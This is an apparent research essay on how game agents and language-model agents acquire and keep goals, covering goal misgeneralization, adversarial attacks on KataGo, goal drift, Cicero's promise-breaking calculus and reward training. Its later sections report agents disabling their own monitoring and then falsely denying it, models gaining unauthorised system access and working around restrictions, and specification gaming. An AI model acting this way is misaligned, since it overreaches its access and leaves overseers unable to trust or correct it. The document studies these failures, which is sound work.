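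Another commenter pointed out that a planner maximises its own internal evaluation of outcomes, so its behaviour depends on which concepts that evaluation learned in training. This is right about AlphaZero, whose search relies on learned value estimates, and it means a consequentialist could in principle have learned to value honesty. But the commenter also warned that a powerful search can find plans that the evaluation wrongly rates as honest.

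The most direct objection to Byrnes's view of imitation is that people invent things, so a good enough imitator of people should invent things too. Byrnes answers that a language model can imitate a student before and after a month of studying category theory, but not the process by which the student learned. He argues that even a model that had read the diaries of 1,000 such students could not use what it learned about studying to create an entirely new field.

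In 2025 Byrnes debated this point with Cole Wyeth, using AlphaZero as the test case. In their example, someone trains AlphaZero to a rating of 2500 and saves copies along the way. A second network learns from these copies how AlphaZero improves. They debated whether the second network could continue the process to 3500 by itself, without self-play or any change to its weights. Both thought today's networks could not. Wyeth thought a future imitator could, if it had a simulator of the game and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

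Another participant described how a language model might follow AlphaZero's method in text. It would write out a Go position with an estimated value for each point, consider 14 moves and 14 replies to each, and correct its estimates. Training on the corrected estimates would improve its judgement for the next round. Byrnes did not dispute that this could work, but the training changes the weights, which his test ruled out. The improvement would also come from looking ahead under the rules of Go and from the results of finished games. An imitator that improved this way would have learned to do reinforcement learning, which supports Byrnes's claim that progress beyond the examples needs feedback from outcomes. The example does not show whether the imitator would keep its human-like aims.

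### What reward training adds to language models

Byrnes cites *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) to support the claim that language models rely on imitation. The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A high pass@256 therefore shows that a model can solve many of the problems, even if it rarely succeeds on any given attempt.

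One 7-billion-parameter model had these scores on mathematics problems outside its training set:

| Reward training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve given many attempts. Of 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems and usually found at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely works.

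Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning extended the range of problems it could solve. Imitation therefore introduced new methods in these experiments, while reward made the model use existing methods more reliably. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, discovered its methods through reward alone. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models differ because they can produce so many different texts that they need pretraining to have any chance of earning a reward, and they then seldom try anything that pretraining made improbable.

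Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, under a common training method, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the method judges each attempt against the group's average. If every attempt fails, every attempt equals the average, so none counts as better or worse. The same would happen in the chess position above if people played the sacrifice only once in 10,000 games, because a learner that started from human habits and made eight attempts at a time would try the sacrifice in fewer than one group in a thousand.

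Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability, then trained them with reward, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas reward training alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Training that includes reward can therefore extend what a model can do, although the new methods may have come from the teacher. Cai and colleagues also cite studies with more optimistic results, including one in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the models' range without a teacher's help. All the models that Yue and Cai tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models, which developers train with far more reinforcement learning.

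### Results beyond the training data

By mid-2026, language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved open problems in mathematics. They cannot have copied the solutions, because nobody had written them down. This refutes the simplest version of the claim that imitation confines a language model to what people already know. Byrnes accepts that language models can go a step beyond their data, as an individual expert does. His narrower claim is that they could not build one new field on top of another for centuries.

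These solutions don't show whether imitation or reward was responsible for them. When asked what would challenge his view, Byrnes described results that a model with only pretraining would have about a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing, even with the cleverest sampling methods. He said such results might confuse him, but he distinguished that from changing his mind. Solving an open problem meets this standard only if every way of reaching a solution was that improbable before reward training, and testing this would require the pretrained version of the model.

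The distinction between finding new methods and using old ones more reliably also becomes less useful as problems get longer. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 10⁻⁵⁰. If reward training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the chance becomes about 0.5%, and a few hundred attempts will probably succeed. The training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, but the model can now find a proof that was practically out of reach before. AlphaGo Zero's development was similar in one respect, because its first, random network already gave some tiny probability to every game it would later play.

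Mathematics also makes it easy to combine imitation with a test of results, because a program can often check a proof. A language model that proposes thousands of arguments and keeps those that pass is searching for an outcome, even if each proposal resembles human work. This suggests that Byrnes is right that outcomes matter for going beyond human examples, but that his two explanations can both apply to the same system. Such a search alone does not imply the ruthlessness he predicts, since a system that searches only for proofs has no more opportunity to harm anyone than AlphaZero has.

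Whether or not reward adds new abilities, it changes what a model tends to do, and goal-directedness depends on both tendencies and abilities. The model whose first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2% to 28.3% became much more reliable at producing correct answers. Reward can also strengthen unwanted tendencies, such as the specification gaming that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured.

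## How stable trained and prompted goals are

Reward and imitation both shape what an agent tries to do, but neither guarantees that it will keep trying. Its goal can also be stable in one respect and unstable in another. For an agent whose aim is to win a chess game, we can ask about four kinds of stability:

- Over a long run: is it still trying to win at move 100?
- Under distraction or conflicting instructions: does it keep trying to win when someone asks it for a draw?
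- In unfamiliar situations: does it try to win from a starting position unlike any in its training?
- Under deliberate change: does it go on trying to win after its operator has decided that it should lose?

People usually want the first three kinds of stability, but stability under deliberate change is often a drawback, because an operator may have good reasons to change the goal.

### Game agents during play

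AlphaZero's aim depends on its network's weights and on the rules its search uses, and neither changes during a game. It evaluates a position the same way at move 150 as at move 5, and it doesn't rely on an instruction that it could forget. Its opponent can influence it only by making legal moves and can't persuade it to aim for a draw. AlphaStar's weights also stay fixed during a game, but its network keeps a memory of the game so far, which could in principle alter its play late in a long game.

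Changing a game agent's goal usually means retraining it with a different reward. For example, giving AlphaZero new rules would not by itself change the values it has learned. Decision Transformer is a partial exception because it takes a target score as input, but a user can only ask it for more or less of the reward recorded in its training data.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

A fixed reward doesn't ensure that the agent learns the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

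The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent competently pursued the wrong goal in a new situation although the training reward was correct. An agent that died or got stuck would have shown a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes.

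An agent can often get the coin without having learned to seek it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way to the right. The trained agent's small advantage may only come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the coin's position during training largely stopped agents from learning to go right instead of getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of levels, and doing so in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results. In the other 98%, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so which goal the agent learned depended on the few levels with randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead spread the coins over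 the rightmost fifth of every level, and its agent could find coins anywhere.

Other tasks required more varied training. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer led exactly to the cheese.

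It is also hard to specify which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated the value of the agent's position during training. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent went through on all 114 occasions when it reached the wall. But the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. An agent that planned its actions using the critic's values would presumably have stopped at the wall, so the same training could have given a planning agent a different goal.

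In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting, and the agent learned to pursue them as a goal in themselves. When the researchers gave it levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

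Langosco and colleagues separate goal misgeneralization from incompetence by comparing two explanations of a policy's behaviour. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed rule without any aim. Low reward counts as goal misgeneralization only if the behaviour is more probable under the first explanation. They calculated the probability that a policy was an agent in a small grid where they moved the goal square or the starting square. It was 99.99% for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and about 7% for one that got stuck when it started somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

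The CoinRun agent's learned goal was very stable, since the agent kept going right wherever the coin was. The new levels only showed that this goal had never been the intended one.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

An agent that still has the right goal can also fail in unfamiliar situations. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the replies, but in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

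The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs can nevertheless beat the adversary. Human experts can learn its trick and use it against KataGo.

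KataGo loses these games because it misjudges the danger to the ring. Losing the ring doesn't serve any other outcome that KataGo might plausibly be pursuing. The blunder becomes less common with more search, although the adversary still won 72% of games against a version that searched ten million positions per move. We would expect this from a program that is trying to win but evaluates certain positions badly. If we said that the search's real goal was a high estimated value, which it achieves even as it loses, we would also have to say that every chess player who misjudges a position has a goal other than winning.

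The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its self-play training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo then learned to defend. After each of these defences, they trained new adversaries:

| Defence | Positions KataGo searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
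|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network. It also lost to ring attacks. The adversary in the first row used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, but the others used variations on the ring that a person who understood the original trick could handle easily. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, but not slightly different ones. The researchers suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring strategies that those copies never use.

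### What competes to set a language-model agent's aim

A game agent gets its aim from training alone. At least five things can influence a language-model agent's aim during a task:

- the system prompt, which usually comes from the developer or operator
- messages from the user, which may contradict the system prompt
- text that the agent meets while working, such as emails, web pages and the output of tools
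- dispositions from training, such as a tendency to be helpful or to avoid harm
- the record of earlier work, including summaries and sometimes the actions of another agent

Trained dispositions can override a direct instruction. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a test of Claude by researchers at Anthropic, its developer. In the scenario, Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude kept raising the alarm after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. Because the researchers constructed the scenario, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic has also described cases in which a model acted on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

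Summarizing an agent's older context can affect its goal by leaving things out. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, warns that this compaction can silently erase content, which may include an instruction.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Goal drift is hard to notice because it emerges gradually from actions that each look reasonable (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by giving an agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent managed a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks suited one goal and some the other.

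Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that competitors were doing better or that a pension fund needed higher returns. None of these messages directly instructed it to change its goal.

The drift score compares the agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If it put 80% of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift.

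The more capable models did not always drift less. With the simple prompt and the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while smaller models from the same families scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The emails that caused the most drift appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. The emails may therefore have worked partly by activating a trained disposition, although Arike and colleagues could not rule out that the two sets of emails differed in strength.

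In a harder test, the researchers instructed the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to minimising emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters and filled over 90,000 tokens. Across the models, agents failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. When asked at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini agents stated a wrong goal in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents never did.

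The distance of the original instruction was not by itself the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with nonsense. The more nonsense the context contained, the worse the agent did afterwards, which suggests that it was continuing the pattern of its earlier replies. This evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, but such behaviour would be natural for a model pretrained to continue text.

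### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When given a forceful prompt and the goal of maximising profits, all the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. The system prompt still stated the profit goal, but the context contained a long record of GPT-4o mini departing from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and the open model Qwen3-235B generally drifted further. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. This is a practical concern for teams of agents, where a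 stronger agent often continues work that a weaker one began.

Some of this apparent drift was probably due to misunderstanding the prompt. GPT-5-mini struggled when the prompt did not make clear that it should also sell stocks the fund already held and reinvest the money, but it recovered fully when the prompt made this explicit. An agent that fails to sell the old stocks may therefore have the right goal but not recognize that selling them is part of the task.

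The models recovered much better in a second setting, where the agent had to sort a queue of emergency room patients, perhaps because this is simpler than managing a portfolio. Only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably after taking over a run in which GPT-4o mini had yielded to pressure. However, the instructed goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure to abandon it included the deaths of critically ill patients. A drift score of zero means that the agent kept putting insured patients first as patients died, so low drift is good only if the instructed goal is good.

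### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Besides drifting gradually away from its goal, an agent can behave erratically without moving towards any other goal. *The Horizon Gap* describes this in Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear connection with the context filling up, so running out of memory doesn't explain them.

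Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

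Suppose a coding agent's program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If the agent passes in 60% of attempts, its average score is 0.6. Its bias² is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to a total error of 0.40. Its error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so an agent that passes 90% of the time has a higher error-incoherence, 90%, even though it fails less often.

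Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In every setting, errors were less consistent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those tasks also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Accuracy was similar, but the errors in the longer attempts were considerably less consistent.

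The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, networks learned to imitate a simple optimisation program step by step. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers reduced the variance without affecting the bias. AlphaZero's search makes a similar correction by averaging hundreds of evaluations before each move, but an agent cannot use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

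Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data support this only indirectly. A model can answer an exam question differently each time because it doesn't know the answer, so such variation isn't evidence about its goals. Consistent errors don't establish a wrong goal either, since KataGo consistently blunders with rings of stones even though its goal is right. The researchers also note that their tasks had well-specified targets, and that consistent errors could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing.

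### Excessive persistence

An agent can also be too persistent. A person who gives an agent a task usually expects it to respect limits that the instruction doesn't mention, and to stop if it can't do the task within them. An over-persistent agent ignores those limits and keeps pursuing the goal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from tests and internal work in which Claude worked around restrictions or took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the known cases minimal.

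Earlier in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given", so by the standard of the investment experiments they had not drifted. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had plenty of time to work on it.

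When an agent exceeds its instructions, it is not always clear that persistence is the cause. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. An overzealous agent has the right goal but too little regard for limits, while one that evades monitoring has acquired a goal nobody gave it. The false denial is harder to explain as zeal for a coding task, though an agent might deny the change to make its work look complete.

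### Correcting and corrupting a goal

If a prompt can set an agent's goal, another prompt can correct or corrupt it. AlphaZero doesn't take prompts, so malicious text can't corrupt its goal. But a designer who finds that a game-playing agent has learned to run right instead of collecting coins can't correct it with a prompt, and the attempts to repair KataGo show that retraining may fix only the cases it covers.

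Menon and colleagues tested both sides of this trade-off in the investment fund. In one test, they replaced the system prompt after 15 quarters, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. In the other, they set profit as the goal in the system prompt, then immediately asked for low emissions instead in a user message.

| Model | Adopted the new system prompt's goal | Kept the system prompt's goal against the user |
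|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reliably | In every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reliably | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Consistently failed | Second only to the GPT-5 models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Consistently failed | Rarely |

Claude ignored the operator's change to its goal but accepted one from the user, possibly because its context in the first test already contained 15 quarters of its own profit-seeking, which it continued. It was much better at adopting the new goal with reasoning switched on. A strong tendency to continue past actions can thus protect a goal from outside pressure, but it can also prevent an operator from correcting that goal.

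GPT-5.1 did well on both tests, so an agent can resist some changes to its goal and accept others. To do this, it has to recognize who is entitled to change the goal. In these tests, the only sign of authority was whether the text appeared in the system prompt or a user message. Anyone who gained control of the system prompt could therefore redirect the agent as easily as its operator could.

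## Systems that combine language models with search or reinforcement learning

AlphaZero's goal is in its weights and its search does most of the planning, while a language-model agent gets its goal from a prompt and relies on the model to plan. Hybrid systems divide these roles differently. A search program can direct a language model, or a game planner can choose moves while a language model negotiates them with other players. Developers also train language models by rewarding answers that a program verifies as correct, and connect them to verification programs that are as exact as the rules of chess.

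### Searching over text

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, introduced RAP (Reasoning via Planning), which runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's over steps written in words. The same language model proposes the steps and predicts their results. One of their tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks into given stacks. There, one iteration of the search works like this:

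1. A program lists the moves that the rules allow, such as picking up the orange block, and the model gives each a probability.
2. The model predicts how the blocks would stand after a move.
3. The program compares this predicted arrangement with the goal. The reward is higher if more of the goal's conditions hold and if the model considered the move likely.
4. The search continues to the end of a plan, then passes the rewards back up the tree.

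The table shows how often each method solved puzzles that need two, four or six moves.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

In one puzzle, the model started by putting the orange block on the red one, which met one condition of the goal but blocked another. Without search, it could not go back and change that move. RAP, which adds search, made the same mistake in its first iterations, then went back and found a plan that worked. These models are long out of date, but comparing the same model with and without search is still informative.

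RAP receives its goal entirely at run time. Editing the target arrangement changes the rewards immediately, without any retraining. RAP can count satisfied conditions for any arrangement of blocks, whereas AlphaZero needs learned values to judge an unfinished game.

Few tasks have such a convenient measure of progress. For school mathematics problems, RAP asks the model whether each of its own steps is useful, and uses the probability that it answers "Yes" as part of the reward. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that the same model proposes and evaluates the steps, so one misconception can affect both the proposal and the evaluation. Search also helped less on these problems. RAP raised accuracy from 29.4% to 48.6%, but sampling ten ordinary answers and taking the most common one scored 46.8%.

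*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, a method that uses the real results of actions instead of the model's predictions. The model proposes several actions, the environment carries out each one, and the model rates the resulting situations. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the scaffold includes this note in later attempts.

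On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly with the *ReAct* loop and 42% when it had 250 attempts. LATS reached 63% with about the same number of samples, so how it organised the search mattered as well as the number of attempts. Most of the gain depended on the model's ratings of unfinished work, and accuracy fell to 37% without them. In all these tests, the agent received feedback on whether its answer was right, which rarely happens in ordinary use. LATS used about 173,000 tokens for each question it solved.

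LATS has to return to earlier states. A scaffold can do this in a conversation by pasting in the old text, but it can't do so after an irreversible action. In a simulated online shop, LATS raised GPT-3.5's average score from 53.8 to 75.9 by making up to 30 attempts at each shopping task. Each attempt ends when the agent buys something, so in a real shop the customer would have to pay for the failed attempts too.

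### A language model that learned only games

Search around a language model can also serve a goal fixed in training. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a network with the architecture of Google's Gemini models only on board games written as text. Given a chess position, the network writes the legal moves, an estimated chance of winning after each, and the position that a move leads to. It learned the estimates from Stockfish's evaluations.

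In external search, as Schultz and colleagues call it, an AlphaZero-type program builds the search tree and calls the network for the moves, values and new positions, so it needs no chess rules during play. The network's rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 points. The ratings are approximate because their scale comes from fast games, which the versions with search are too slow to play.

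Internal search needs no outside program, because the network is trained to continue search trees written out as text. It writes down its best few moves, the positions they lead to and the values of those positions, then uses these values to revise its first ranking. In one example, the move it first ranked highest did not win, and the written search found the only move that did. The network played better when the prompt asked for a wider or deeper tree. By any ordinary definition, the language model is planning within a single output.

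The network cannot follow an instruction to lose, because it never learned ordinary language. Its aim comes from Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning, so, like Ruoss and colleagues' networks, it may play aimlessly when many moves win. Schultz and colleagues fixed this in the basic network by also training it to output Stockfish's chosen move. They did not do this for internal search, and had to stop those games once one side was decisively ahead.

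### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nobody has to keep a promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, an agent from Meta that combines a planner with a language model. In one of their examples, Cicero plays France, is at war with England and has just proposed a truce. England agrees to withdraw if France does too. Cicero then goes through these steps:

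1. A network that learned from human games predicts each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions, on the assumption that players also want to do well. It estimates an 85% chance that England will withdraw.
3. The planner chooses Cicero's own moves, which include pulling back its fleet, and a likely English move that would suit Cicero.
4. A language model writes a message that fits these intended moves, which the researchers call intents.
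5. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the intended moves or would weaken Cicero's position.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. When Cicero was playing France and England sent a hostile reply, the planner predicted an attack and used a fleet to attack first. When England asked France to vacate two territories, Cicero did not agree, because doing so would have left it too exposed.

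To predict a player's moves, the planner repeatedly gives each action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where τ(a) is how often people would choose the action, Q(a) is its expected value and λ sets how much human habits count. Suppose that people would defend 80% of the time and attack 20%, and that defending is worth 0.3 and attacking 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives attacking a probability of 40%. With λ at 0.01, the probability is over 99.9%.

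Cicero chooses its own moves by picking the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ set to 0.003. Because τ depends on the messages Cicero has sent, breaking a promise carries a penalty. If a person who had sent the same messages would attack one time in 1,000, the penalty for attacking is 0.003 × log 1,000, or about 0.02. Cicero would therefore break a promise for any gain in expected value above that. Bakhtin and colleagues call its messages largely honest, and each message does reflect the moves Cicero plans at the time. But Cicero may change its plan afterwards, and it does not account for how a betrayal would affect its relationships later in the game.

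Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Experts judged that 93% of the language model's messages fitted the plan when the model received the intended moves, compared with 83% when it received only the board and the conversation.

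Cicero's goal is encoded in its planner's value function, which is learned through self-play, so training fixes the goal as it does for AlphaZero. The language model was trained to imitate human messages and receives a new instruction from the planner for each one. Another player can change Cicero's predictions and therefore its actions, but not its goal. Human data matters even more for Cicero than for AlphaStar, because an agent that learned only from copies of itself could develop conventions that no human ally would understand, however long it trained.

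### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for checkable answers

In the hybrids described so far, a program outside the language model does the searching or planning, except in Schultz and colleagues' internal search. Reinforcement learning can instead change how the model itself works through a problem. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, which a program checked. They also rewarded it for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but the reward did not depend on how it reasoned.

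For each question, the model writes 16 outputs. Output i, with reward rᵢ, gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training raises the probability of outputs with positive scores and lowers that of outputs with negative scores. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A small penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model. AlphaStar had a similar penalty for departures from human play throughout training, but DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved overall.

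During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew much longer and came to include checks of earlier steps and alternative solutions, although no one had designed a search procedure or shown the model examples of one. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its outputs.

The team had also tried tree search and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the two reasons they gave. First, text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess. White and Black each have 20 legal first moves, which makes 400 possible pairs, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token sequences. The team limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could trap the model in a local optimum, a solution that no nearby alternative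 improves. Second, the search needed a network to judge partial solutions. AlphaZero's cycle of improvement depends on such a network, but the team found theirs hard to train.

This was one team's experience and does not show that the approach cannot work. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into the same kind of training. It adds text in blocks of 256 tokens, which keeps the tree to about 64 levels for an answer of 16,384 tokens. In tests with longer blocks, the search was less likely to find correct solutions.

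Training gives such a model a general tendency to produce correct answers, and the prompt supplies the particular question. Reward for correct answers does little to make a model follow instructions in general, as the later stages of the project show. To turn R1-Zero's method into a usable product, the team built DeepSeek-R1 by first training the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applying reward for reasoning. This reward raised the competition score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but the instruction-following score rose only from 71.7% to 72.0%. Further examples and a final round of reward, partly for helpfulness, raised the instruction-following score to 83.3%.

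No program can check helpfulness exactly, so a second network trained on human preferences supplied the reward. Guo and colleagues used this reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with longer training the language model learned to exploit the second network's errors. Chess programs do not have this problem, because the rules of chess determine exactly who won.

### From single answers to long tasks

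DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that most of the model's training examples were single exchanges, which may have limited it in longer conversations. Later agents learn from whole runs, in which the model works inside a scaffold, calls tools and reads the results. A program then checks the outcome, for example by testing the code the model wrote.

The same formula can compute the reward for a complete run instead of an answer. If 4 of 16 runs succeed and each contains 100 tool calls, every action in a successful run gets the same score of 1.73, including the useless ones. Helpful actions stand out only over many runs, because they occur more often in successful ones. Long runs also take longer to check, which is why Guo and colleagues had made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning in software engineering.

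An agent trained this way resembles a game agent more than a pretrained model does, because it has learned from the results of its own actions. But it still gets each task from a prompt, and success may mean passing a test that measures only part of what the user wanted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured specification gaming that exploits this difference between the test and the user's intent.

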